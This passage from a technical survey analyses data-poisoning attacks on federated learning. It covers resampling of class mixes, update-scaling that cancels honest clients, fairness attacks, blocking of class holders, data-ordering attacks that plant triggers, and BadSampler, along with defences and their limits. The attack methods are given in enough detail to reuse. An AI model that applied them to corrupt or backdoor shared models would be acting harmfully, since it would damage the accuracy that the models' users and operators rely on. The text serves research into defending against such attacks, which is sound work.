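The log-odds have no such limit because they depend on the ratio between shares. In the earlier rare-class example, an attacker with a weight of 5% cut a class's share from 6% to 1% by replacing its own examples of that class. The total variation distance is 0.05, which equals the attacker's weight. If the attacker spreads the replacements over the other classes in proportion to their shares, the log-odds of the rare class against any of them fall by 1.84. The inflated dataset produced a smaller shift with more than ten times the weight.

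A party that could see the labels could limit the damage further, at least if honest sources were alike. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) study a collector that receives $k$ or more samples from each source, where a fraction $\epsilon$ of the sources are malicious and every honest source lies within a distance $\delta$ of the true distribution. The smallest achievable error is on the order of $\delta+\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$. With a tenth of the sources malicious and 1,000 samples from each, $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.003, ignoring constants, far below the bound of 0.1. In federated learning, however, the server doesn't see the samples, and honest clients' class mixes may differ so much that $\delta$ dominates the error.

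### What genuine examples cannot do

A client that only resamples has a restricted choice of gradients. At a fixed model $w$, everything it can send in FedSGD has the form

$$g=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\nabla\ell(w;x_i,y_i), \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

where $i$ runs over its stored examples and $\lambda_i$ is the share of training that example $i$ receives. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the per-example gradients. Drawn in two dimensions, it would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A client that treats all examples of a class alike is restricted further, to the convex hull of the class gradients $G_y$.

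A client that only resamples its data sends a gradient inside the convex hull of its examples' gradients, so it can't send one longer than the longest of them. If all its examples push a parameter down, no resampling can push it up, so the client can't reverse its honest gradient as a sign-flipping attacker does. A client without any examples of class $c$ sends $\bar{s}_c$ as the gradient for that class's output bias. This is never negative, so the client can lower the bias but not raise it. A client that multiplies its update by ten before sending it can leave the convex hull, and one that alters its inputs or labels can create gradients outside it.

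Published results that equate data poisoning with arbitrary gradients may seem to contradict this limit. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model that a penalty term ties to the global one. They prove that if an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending gradients that converge, it can get arbitrarily close to the same target by choosing a dataset and training honestly on it. The theorem requires convex losses and a guarantee that any honest user with enough data ends up with the model they prefer. The proof first replaces the attacker's gradients with a fixed local model that has the same effect. The attacker then fabricates enough data for honest training to produce that local model.

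The last step requires an attacker who can choose its data freely. In a test with MNIST digits, ten honest users held 60,000 images, and the attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It succeeded with 2,000 fabricated points, placed near the boundaries between classes and labelled to suit its target. Some had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version with valid pixels needed far more data. A client with genuine, correctly labelled digits can't make such points, so the theorem doesn't show that resampling can reach an arbitrary target.

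Farhadkhani and colleagues also state that their theory generally does not cover deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters. The theory does cover training only the last layer on top of fixed earlier ones. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) extend the idea to whole neural networks in a worst case. They reconstruct data points that produce a malicious gradient, and poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a model to random guessing. These results partly answer whether poisoned data can imitate a crafted update, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* left open, but only for attackers who can invent examples.

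### What several local steps add

In FedAvg a client takes many steps before it reports, and the convex hull limit applies to each step separately. After two steps the client's model is

$$w_2 = w_0-\eta\,g(w_0)-\eta\,g\bigl(w_0-\eta\,g(w_0)\bigr)$$

When a client takes several local steps before averaging, its class mix affects the update in two ways. It weights the class gradients at each step, and it influences the parameters at which the client computes every gradient after the first. The update is therefore no longer a weighted sum of fixed class gradients. The averaged model can differ from one trained on the pooled data because each client moves towards its own optimum, an effect called client drift.

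Drift can strengthen a resampling attack. Suppose every client starts with an ideal classifier for balanced data and trains only its output biases, to their local optimum. The honest clients leave the log-odds of class 0 against class 1 unchanged. The attacker's data is 1% class 0 and 19% class 1, so its log-odds shift by $\log(1/19)=-2.94$. Averaging the ten models gives a shift of −0.29, compared with −0.18 from training on the pooled data. With the inflated dataset, averaging gives −1.55 instead of −1.03. The averaged shift doesn't grow over further rounds, because the honest clients undo it locally each time and the attacker restores it.

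If the attacker drops class 0 completely, its local training has no optimum. The bias of class 0 keeps falling as long as the client trains, but more and more slowly, because each step is proportional to the probability the model still gives to that class. Training on the pooled data would give a finite shift, because 9% of that data would still be class 0. The number of local steps therefore affects how much harm a given class mix can do.

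Zhao and colleagues bound the distance between the federated model and one trained on pooled data. Each round enlarges any distance left over from earlier rounds and adds at most

$$\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\Bigl(\sum_y|p_k(y)-p(y)|\Bigr)\,g_{\max}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}a_k^{\,j}$$

Here $p$ is the class mix of the pooled data, $T$ is the number of local steps, and $g_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class gradient. The factor $a_k$ is at least one and grows with the step size and with how quickly the class gradients change as the model's parameters change. With a single local step, the last sum is empty and adds nothing, which agrees with FedSGD. The inner sum over classes is twice the total variation distance between client $k$'s class mix and $p$.

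They tested how accuracy depends on this distance by running FedAvg on ten honest clients for 500 rounds, with one local pass per round. The clients' class mixes were equally skewed, but the skews cancelled out, so the pooled data stayed balanced. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with their distances halved to match total variation.

| Distance of every client from the pooled mix | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
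|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.57 | 98.60 | 98.35 | 97.99 | 97.56 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.99 | 80.90 | 78.17 | 73.79 | 69.05 | 43.96 |
| Spoken keywords | 84.96 | 84.61 | 83.31 | 79.79 | 75.65 | 44.75 |

The pooled mix was balanced throughout, so the loss of accuracy comes from drift and not from an overall shortage of any class. The loss becomes severe only when clients hold little besides one class. In the ten-client example, only the attacker is at a distance of 0.09, which is half the smallest skew in the table, so its drift should hardly affect overall accuracy, although these figures can't rule out a loss on a single class. In a separate comparison, five local passes gave nearly the same accuracy curves as one. This is hard to reconcile with a bound that grows with every step, but a single pass already contained at least 50 steps.

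*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects for drift by having each client record its average gradient and adjust its local steps by the difference between this and the average over all clients. If every client follows the protocol, this should remove the part of the attack's effect that comes from drift, bringing −0.29 back towards −0.18. It can't remove the rest, because it moves clients towards an average that includes the attacker's resampled data.

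### Why a downsampled class gets a noisier gradient

The mean gradient of a class is an estimate, and its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. When the attacker cuts class 0 from 100 images to ten, the error in $G_0$ grows by a factor of about 3.2. The class also has a tenth of its former weight in the client's gradient, so its signal there falls to a tenth, while its noise falls only to about a third. The class's contribution is therefore less reliable as well as smaller.

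Small batches make this worse. If the client draws batches of ten from its 1,000 examples, about 35% of them contain no class-0 image before downsampling and about 90% afterwards. After downsampling, most local steps therefore include no gradient from a class-0 image, while images of the other classes keep lowering the class-0 bias. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) shows that imbalance makes a rare class's gradient both smaller and noisier in direction. Enlarging that gradient to match the others therefore doesn't fully compensate unless the batches are large.

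Their analysis also explains why a rare class can get worse at the start of training while overall accuracy rises. For two classes, let $C$ be the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's, with class shares included, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. A small step along the combined gradient reduces the rare class's loss only if

$$1+C\cos\theta>0$$

If the class gradients conflict, $\cos\theta$ is negative, and a large enough $C$ violates the condition. In an experiment with a 60:1 class ratio, the model learned to recognise the common class within the first pass over the data, while its accuracy on the rare class stayed at zero.

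Consider only classes 0 and 1, and suppose their mean gradients have equal length. On the attacker's own data, $C$ is 19, so its first local steps harm class 0 once $\cos\theta$ drops below −0.05, a slight conflict. On the pooled data, $C$ is 1.2 and the threshold is −0.83, so a step on the averaged gradient improves class 0 unless the two gradients are strongly opposed.

### Whether the effect survives long training

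Networks large enough to fit every training example may not follow the log-odds formula. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. Networks with different class weights then agreed on 82% of test images, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%.

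The formula for cross-entropy suggests why. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin $m$, the gap between the correct logit and the next highest, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Weighting the example by $r$ gives

$$r\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log r)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log r$. Even for a weight of 256 that is only 5.5. If the network can separate the classes completely, training never reaches a minimum, because larger logits always reduce the loss a little further. The margins keep growing while $\log r$ stays fixed, until the weight no longer matters to where the boundary lies. Theory for linear models, which motivated Byrd and Lipton's experiments, shows that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on how often each one appears.

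The shift of −0.18 depends on the assumption that some inputs could belong to either class. A network that fits every training example behaves as if no such inputs existed. This can happen even when the data is ambiguous. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the network fitted the false labels too, and the importance weights still had little effect.

Later work largely confirms the finding but limits its scope. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the effect fades once a model separates its training data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found an early effect that disappears. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the loss function. Cross-entropy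 falls off exponentially as the margin grows, and weights keep their influence with losses that fall off more slowly, even in very large models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. It studies weighting when only the last layer is retrained and the model can't fit all the data.

To study early training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten each. Without class weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With class weights, it improved on all four digits together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes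 how soon the network learns each distinction but not the final result of training.

All these experiments trained a single model on data in one place, so applying their results to federated learning requires some inference. The effect of duplication fades only if the model fits all the training data and then trains for much longer. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes through the data before versions of the language model BERT with heavy class weights settled, although people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Duplication will therefore often still have an effect if a federation stops training at a target accuracy, uses a small model, or has too much varied data to memorise. Common training choices also preserve some of the effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stops the margins from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers,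 also kept the class weights relevant, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not.

An attacker is less likely to succeed in a small consortium that trains a large network for hundreds of rounds without such regularisation. Once the global model fits the attacker's images, their gradients are close to zero, so repeating the images twelve times has little effect on the update. An accuracy loss measured halfway through such a run could overstate the damage to the finished model.

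### When removing examples still matters

Removing examples can have a lasting effect even when duplicating them does not, because removal changes which points the boundary has to separate. Byrd and Lipton also trained networks on data from which they had removed some of either the cats or the dogs. These networks assigned more test images to the larger class, along with more images of unrelated objects and random noise. Weighting the loss to offset the imbalance did not correct this. A client can therefore produce different models with the same effective class mix, depending on whether it removes examples of one class or repeats examples of the other.

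For a network that fits all its data, the effect of removing examples depends on whether other clients hold similar ones. In the ten-client example, 910 of 1,000 class-0 images remain, and they probably cover nearly everything that the missing 90 showed. If an attacker withholds 500 of the 600 examples of a rare class, the federation probably loses whole regions of that class. Random deletion may still spare the few examples near the boundary, but an attacker who chooses what to delete can remove exactly those.

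Unlike exact duplicates, augmented copies lie at new points, so they can move the decision boundary even after long training. But they stay close to their originals, so they can't replace kinds of examples that no client still trains on. If the lung clinic withholds its 60 tuberculosis X-rays, the general hospital can repeat or rotate its own 30 until the federation's tuberculosis share is back to 12%, but the model may still miss forms of the disease that appear only in the clinic's X-rays.

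## Attacks that raise accuracy on some classes and lower it on others

In *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, Rance and Svoboda used one client in ten to cut accuracy on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 90% to below 1%. Their client trained on a very skewed class mix and adjusted its update to cancel the updates the honest clients would send. The adjustment probably caused most of the drop, because under the log-odds formula, one client in ten that resamples its data and sends an ordinary update should change the global model only slightly.

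### An update that cancels the honest clients

The attacker starts from the change it wants in the global model, the target update $m$. To find it, the client trains the current model only on images of classes 0 and 1. Sending $m$ itself would achieve little, because the server averages it with the honest updates. The client can't see those updates, so it estimates them by training on ordinary data of its own. If all $N$ clients have equal weight and $\hat u$ is the estimated honest update, the attacker sends

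$$v = N m-(N-1)\,\hat u = \hat u + N(m-\hat u)$$

If the estimate $\hat u$ is right, the average of all the updates is exactly $m$, the update a client would send if it only trained on two classes. That update can be written as $\hat u+(m-\hat u)$. The attack multiplies the skewed part, $m-\hat u$, by the number of clients, so the honest clients lose their influence on the result.

Rance and Svoboda trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, with one malicious client among 3, 10 or 30. The attack began either in the first round or at round 80, when the model already worked well. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

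| Clients | Attack | Classes 0 and 1 | Other eight classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 92.45 | 90.67 | 91.03 |
| 3 | From round 80 | 93.35 | 0.34 | 18.94 |
| 3 | From the start | 89.65 | 0.06 | 17.89 |
| 10 | None | 94.35 | 90.19 | 91.02 |
| 10 | From round 80 | 91.60 | 0.73 | 18.90 |
| 10 | From the start | 78.25 | 0.03 | 15.67 |
| 30 | None | 91.30 | 85.67 | 86.87 |
| 30 | From round 80 | 87.05 | 0.11 | 17.50 |
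| 30 | From the start | 84.00 | 0.06 | 16.85 |

The favoured classes improved in only one of the six attacks, by less than a point. Rance and Svoboda describe the attack as mainly a denial of service on the other classes, and say that a client that only wanted better accuracy on its own classes would do better to train a local model. The attack worked about as well with 30 clients as with three, which makes sense because the multiplier grows with the number of clients.

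Without the multiplier, the same two-class client would raise the shares of classes 0 and 1 in a ten-client federation from 10% to 14% each and lower the others to 9%. For an ideal classifier, the log-odds of a neglected class against a favoured one would fall by 0.44. The classifier would then get some ambiguous images wrong, and client drift could make this worse, but the damage would be far less than losing eight classes. Rance and Svoboda didn't test this client without the multiplier, or one with a less extreme dataset, so they didn't measure the effect of class skew alone.

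The honest updates were easy to predict because honest clients drew their data from one distribution and every client took part in every round. The images for the two-class training came from the clients' pooled data, so they could include images that a real attacker wouldn't have. The threat model assumes that fewer than 10% of clients are malicious, but only the 30-client test meets this condition.

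Rance and Svoboda tested no defence. They expect the malicious updates to be larger than honest ones, so a server could weaken the attack by limiting the length of updates. A limit close to the length of a typical honest update would remove most of the attacker's multiplier. Overall accuracy of 19% would also alert any server that has test data.

### How much harm honest imbalance does

Experiments with honest clients show how class skew can affect a model when updates are of normal size. Xiao and Wang trained small image networks for 50 rounds, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round, and averaged the results of 15 runs. In some tests, every client downsampled the same four classes. In others, the classes were balanced across the federation, but each client held only a few of them. Accuracy is again in percent.

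| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced on every client | 98.93 | 62.54 |
| Four classes cut to a tenth | 97.78 | 47.81 |
| Four classes cut to a twentieth | 96.86 | 43.89 |
| Four classes cut to a sixtieth (MNIST) or a fiftieth (CIFAR-10) | 93.50 | 42.74 |
| Balanced overall, five classes per client | 98.63 | 58.30 |
| Balanced overall, two classes per client | 97.04 | 41.64 |
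| Balanced overall, one class per client | 67.18 | 10.26 |
| Two classes per client and the most severe cut | 85.98 | 30.66 |

The same skew lowers accuracy far more on photographs than on digits, as one would expect if it mainly causes errors on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10, cutting four classes to a tenth of their size lowered accuracy by 15 points, and cutting them to a fiftieth lowered it by only five more. Xiao and Wang don't report accuracy by class, but under the most severe cut the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. This drop is larger than the drop in accuracy, which suggests that the model had almost stopped recognizing some of the rare classes.

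A single client can rarely cause a 10 to 1 imbalance. Cutting a class to a tenth means removing 90% of the federation's examples of it, and one of ten similar clients holds only 10%. Even the client that inflated its dataset to 10,000 examples produced a ratio of only 2.8 to 1 between its favoured class and the one it cut. Xiao and Wang's results show roughly what to expect if nearly all the clients that hold a class drop most of its examples. They don't show how much of the 15-point loss a smaller imbalance would cause, because Xiao and Wang tested nothing between a balanced federation and a ratio of 10 to 1.

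### When a class loses its holders

Training can also lose a class's data when the server never receives updates from the clients that hold it. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker on the network, such as a compromised router, that blocks these updates. This isn't a resampling attack, because the clients behave honestly. But a group of clients could cause a similar loss by leaving the class out of their training data, and the paper's results show how much accuracy the model would lose.

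Severi and colleagues used handwritten digits (EMNIST, 100 clients), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST, 60 clients) and short texts in 14 categories (DBPedia-14, 60 clients). Only 9, 12 or 15 clients held the target class, which made up half of those clients' data on EMNIST and 60% on the other two datasets. The server picked ten clients per round. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on the target class when the attacker knew from the start which clients held it.

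| Dataset | Holders | None blocked | A third blocked | Two thirds blocked | All blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 9 | 66 | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| EMNIST | 12 | 78 | 61 | 31 | 0 |
| EMNIST | 15 | 80 | 66 | 40 | 0 |
| FashionMNIST | 15 | 55 | 32 | 9 | 0 |
| DBPedia-14 | 15 | 53 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the same number of clients at random lowered accuracy by at most eight points, and usually by far less. The damage therefore comes from losing the class's data rather than from having fewer clients.

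An attacker that sees only encrypted traffic has to infer which clients hold the target class from how the global model changes, and this makes the attack less effective on EMNIST. Blocking five suspected holders out of 15 lowered accuracy only from 80% to 78% on EMNIST, but still lowered it from 53% to 6% on DBPedia-14. The table is the better guide to what happens when clients withhold a class, because clients that agree to do so already know who holds it.

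The 47-point loss on DBPedia-14 is much larger than the change in class mix alone would predict. Blocking five of the 15 holders reduces the class's share of the training data from 15% to about 11%, which shifts an ideal classifier's log-odds by only −0.37. The way the server samples clients may explain part of the difference. Most clients have no examples of the class, so their training lowers its score whenever they take part. About 4% of rounds include no holder when 15 of the 60 clients are holders, and about 14% include none when ten holders are left. Severi and colleagues suggest that in more complex datasets the model forgets the class during such rounds. FashionMNIST had the same numbers of clients and holders but lost only 23 points, so the task or the training method must matter too.

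Some of the loss comes from delayed learning. On EMNIST with ten of 15 holders blocked, accuracy on the class was 15% after 50 rounds, compared with 65% without the attack, and 40% after 100 rounds, compared with 80%. The damage therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Overall accuracy can change little even when an attack sharply lowers accuracy on one class. In a longer DBPedia-14 run, in which the attacker could read the clients' updates, accuracy on one target class fell from 54% to 10%, while overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%. A server would have to test each class separately to detect the drop.

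A client that withholds a class but keeps training sends updates that lower the class's output bias, so it may do more harm than a client whose updates are blocked. However, blocking a client also removes its examples of every other class.

### Picking the remaining holders more often

Severi and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server picks helpful clients more often. The server keeps some labelled examples of the class it wants to protect and records which clients' updates reduce the loss on those examples. It then doubles the chance of picking those clients in later rounds.

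The table gives accuracy on the target class, averaged over three choices of class. Fifteen clients held the class, the attacker saw only encrypted traffic, and the server saw every client's update. The attacker blocked ten clients it suspected of holding the class on EMNIST, and five on the other datasets.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 84% | 76% | 90% |
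| FashionMNIST | 76% | 72% | 87% |
| DBPedia-14 | 67% | 15% | 92% |

Severi and colleagues report that the defence raised accuracy by an average of 6.33, 10.66 and 24.66 points over its level before any attack. Few clients held data from the class to begin with, and selecting those clients more often made up for that shortage as well as repairing the attack's damage.

The defence also worked when secure aggregation hid the individual updates from the server, with averages of 87%, 86% and 89%. It was less effective when the attacker could read the clients' updates and so identify the holders more accurately. On EMNIST, accuracy then recovered from 56% to 75%, short of the original 84%. The study also combined blocking with malicious clients that flipped labels and enlarged their updates, but those results provide little evidence about class mix.

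This defence would only partly help against clients that resample their own data. The server has to know which class needs protection, and it can't recover a class that no remaining client trains on. The defence could even help an attacker, because a client that oversamples the protected class would also reduce the loss on it, so the server might pick that client twice as often.

### Gaps between groups of people

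Some attacks widen the accuracy gap between groups, such as men and women, instead of between classes. The formulas for class mix still apply if each combination of label and group counts as a separate class. But a client that drops smiling women from its photographs also changes the mix of faces within the class "smiling", even if it keeps the share of smiling faces constant.

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) comes closest to testing an attack that selects training data while keeping the client's update at a normal size. The malicious client first trains normally. It then selects the examples it holds from the favoured group that are most likely to harm accuracy on the other group, and trains further on them with their true labels. A penalty keeps the final model close to the normally trained one, so the size of the update doesn't stand out.

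In one test, Meerza and Liu attacked a model that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each participating client had a 10% chance of being malicious. They measured the equal opportunity difference, which here is the gap between men and women in the share of real smiles that the model recognises. It rose from 0.23 to 0.41, while overall accuracy fell only from 91% to 88%. Results were similar on income data and a second set of faces, with 20% of clients malicious.

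The effect depended heavily on what share of its favoured-group examples the client selected. At 10%, the gap on CelebA was 0.25, hardly more than without an attack. At 50%, it reached 0.47, but overall accuracy dropped to 76%. The attack also worked when the groups were spread almost evenly over the clients, with a gap of 0.35.

These results still don't isolate the effect of selection. A second penalty confines most of the changes to neurons that matter little for the favoured group, and Meerza and Liu report no version without it. They also choose examples by their predicted effect, which can do more harm than dropping examples at random.

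*PFAttack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses something closer to plain loss weighting. Some fair-training methods rebalance each batch to make the model rely less on a person's group. The attacker reverses this by giving different weights to each combination of group and label in its own, correctly labelled data. It then enlarges its update to offset its client weight, as in the model-replacement attack. Gao and colleagues report that the attack restored bias under four fairness methods and got past three robust aggregation rules. Because the client also enlarges its update, the results can't show what the weighting would do alone.

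Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, change the loss function to reward a gap between groups, without altering the class mix. They argue that attacks like Rance and Svoboda's are easier to detect because the resulting models also predict poorly. With one malicious client among ten on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, their attack raised the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 0.371 to 0.443 without lowering accuracy.

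When Kasyap and colleagues split the same data between clients by a personal attribute, the gap rose much more, from 0.314 to 0.591, but accuracy dropped from 72% to 60%. The method isn't resampling, but the comparison suggests that an attacker gains influence when groups are concentrated on particular clients. The paper calculates its percentages relative to the gap after the attack, so its headline 90% increase in bias is a rise from 0.001 to 0.010 on one dataset.

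A recent defence gives less weight to clients whose models treat groups unequally. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) sets each client's weight in proportion to $\eta-F_k$, where $F_k$ is the client's own equal opportunity difference and $\eta$ is slightly above one. On Taiwanese credit data, this cut an attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with weighting all clients equally. The method assumes that clients report $F_k$ honestly, but a client that hides how it samples its data could also lie about this score. It also gives no protection when the honest clients' models are already unfair, because the attacker's score then does not stand out.

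### Where class skew does most damage

As the earlier rare-class example showed, a client that drops a class does more harm the more of that class it holds. If $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the whole federation, a client with weight $\alpha$ and its own share $p_k(y)$ holds this fraction of the class:

$$h=\frac{\alpha\,p_k(y)}{P(y)}$$

If the client replaces all its examples of the class with examples of other classes, the class's share falls to $(1-h)P(y)$. For a rare class, the log-odds against all other classes then change by roughly $\log(1-h)$. The table gives the exact change for three earlier cases.

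| Client | Client weight | Class share in its data | Class share in the federation | Fraction held | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten similar clients | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −0.12 |
| Lung clinic (tuberculosis) | 10% | 60% | 12% | 50% | −0.76 |
| Main holder of a rare class | 5% | 100% | 6% | 83% | −1.84 |

The lung clinic has the same weight as one of ten similar clients but can shift the log-odds about six times as far. The main holder of the rare class has half that weight but the largest effect. $h$ increases with a client's weight, and it is also higher when the class is rare or few clients hold it.

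Rare classes are also easier to promote. Suppose a client with 5% of the weight starts with the same class mix as the rest of the federation, then trains on only one class. If that class had a 1% share, its share rises to about 6% and its log-odds rise by 1.8. If it had a 10% share, its share rises to 14.5% and its log-odds rise by only 0.4. In the first case, the model would start to assign many ambiguous inputs to the rare class.

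These figures describe an ideal classifier trained on the pooled data. In the DBPedia-14 test the damage was far greater, so the formula can underestimate the harm when few clients hold a class and the server picks only some clients each round. In a federation of hospitals, one specialist clinic may have a large weight and hold most cases of a rare disease. A keyboard model is exposed mainly in its rarest words, such as those of a minority language, and only if a few phones supply most of the examples.

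## Training only on hard examples

A client can change its update by choosing which examples to use within each class, without changing any class's share of the data. Suppose Hospital A keeps only the hardest tenth of the X-rays in each class. That leaves 48 normal, 9 pneumonia and 3 tuberculosis images, the same 80%, 15% and 5% mix as the full set. The average number of uses, $r(y)$, is then equal for all classes, even though the client has dropped the easier nine tenths of each class.

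Training only on hard examples changes the gradient by the second sum in the formula for augmented data, $\sum_y q(y)\,(G'_y-G_y)$, where $G'_y$ is now the mean gradient of the selected examples. This sum can be large because hard examples produce larger gradients. If the model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.91, the gradient for that class's logit is −0.09. If the probability is only 0.1, the gradient is −0.9, ten times as large.

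The usual measure of difficulty is the loss. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also lists two measures used in trigger attacks outside federated learning, gradient length and how often a model forgets an example.

### Why the order of training matters

The idea of attacking through the choice of batches comes from work on centralised training. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a model saw its training data. Training in small batches assumes that each batch is a random sample, and they point out that few systems test or enforce this.

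Suppose training takes one step on each of $N$ batches. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting model $w_0$, and $H_j$ its Hessian, the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. For small steps,

$$w_N = w_0-\eta\sum_{j} g_j+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{i<j}H_j\,g_i+\dots$$

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because $H_j g_i$ describes how a step on an earlier batch $i$ changes the gradient of a later batch $j$. With two batches, the two orders give final models that differ by $\eta^2(H_2g_1-H_1g_2)$. A FedSGD client takes only one step per round, so it has no order to manipulate.

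Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three attacks:

- Batch reordering keeps the contents of each batch but changes the sequence of batches.
- Batch reshuffling regroups the examples, for instance so that the first batches contain only easy ones and the last only hard ones.
- Batch replacement repeats some examples and leaves out others.

Only replacement can change the effective class mix.

The attacker doesn't need access to the target model because it trains a smaller surrogate model on the same data and sorts examples or batches by the surrogate's loss. The table gives test accuracy in percent for two image datasets and one news text dataset, with batches of 32. Each range covers four ways of sorting.

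| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, same batches every epoch | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, data stored from the first epoch | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, data redrawn every epoch | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

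Reordering alone did little harm when the attacker drew new batches in every epoch. Reusing the first epoch's batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over ten points, but it also repeated the same random crops and rotations, which normally vary from epoch to epoch. Much of that drop probably came from the repeated crops and rotations rather than from the order.

Reshuffling did far more damage because batches sorted by difficulty have very different gradients. Random batches resemble one another, so their order matters little. The accuracies for CIFAR-10 with stored data understate the harm because they come from each run's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still collecting data. After that, the model did little better than random guessing. The 64-point loss that Qiu's survey cites is the difference between normal training and that first epoch.

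A brief attack can have a lasting effect. Shumailov and colleagues manipulated only the tenth epoch of one run, and in one case accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100. The most damaging sequence used batches that each contained a single class, although the class mix over the whole epoch was normal. A federated client could sort its data in the same way, and its class counts would still look normal.

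The expansion above explains why order can matter, but it can't predict these losses. The CIFAR-100 network took about $N = 1{,}560$ steps per epoch with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, so $N\eta$ is about 156 and the terms the expansion omits aren't necessarily small.

Shumailov and colleagues also used replacement to plant a trigger with genuine images. They searched for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images containing the trigger. When the attacker had full access to the model, one trigger made it output the attacker's class for 91% of test images, compared with about 10% without the attack. When the attacker used a surrogate model, the figure was 49% to 68%, depending on batch size. They argue that an attacker who samples enough random batches can approximate almost any gradient, because batch gradients are roughly normally distributed. This can't be literally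 true for a finite dataset, since every batch gradient lies in the convex hull of the examples' gradients.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) derives how quickly training converges when an adversary chooses the order of the training data, for problems in which one set of parameters minimises a loss that another maximises. After enough passes through the data, the error bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of passes. The paper presents this as support for the claim that ordering attacks slow training down, but the bound also implies that training in these problems eventually converges despite the attack.

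In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker chose a short sequence of MNIST digits for the model to train on first. Accuracy was still below normal after five epochs, but every attacked model kept improving, and the paper calls the effect modest. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports a far larger effect. On one task, two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, while random order led to 0.30% with the same data and computation. A third order prevented learning entirely. The effect of order therefore varies greatly between tasks, and it seems to do relatively little harm on handwritten digits.

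### How BadSampler selects examples

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) applied these ideas to federated learning. A malicious client uses some examples repeatedly and others rarely or never, so the attack is a form of replacement, although the paper describes it as a change in the order of clean data. The client doesn't alter any images or labels, or enlarge its update.

The client scores its examples with a surrogate model, a small image network called LeNet-5. In one version of the attack, the client then builds a fixed-size pool of its highest-loss examples and draws all its training batches from that pool. In the main experiments, the pool holds 64 images, twice the batch size. The client updates the pool as training continues.

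The other version learns how to sample. It favours examples whose error is close to a target value, which a reinforcement-learning program adjusts to raise the surrogate's loss on held-out data. The target can be low, so this sampler doesn't always prefer the hardest examples.

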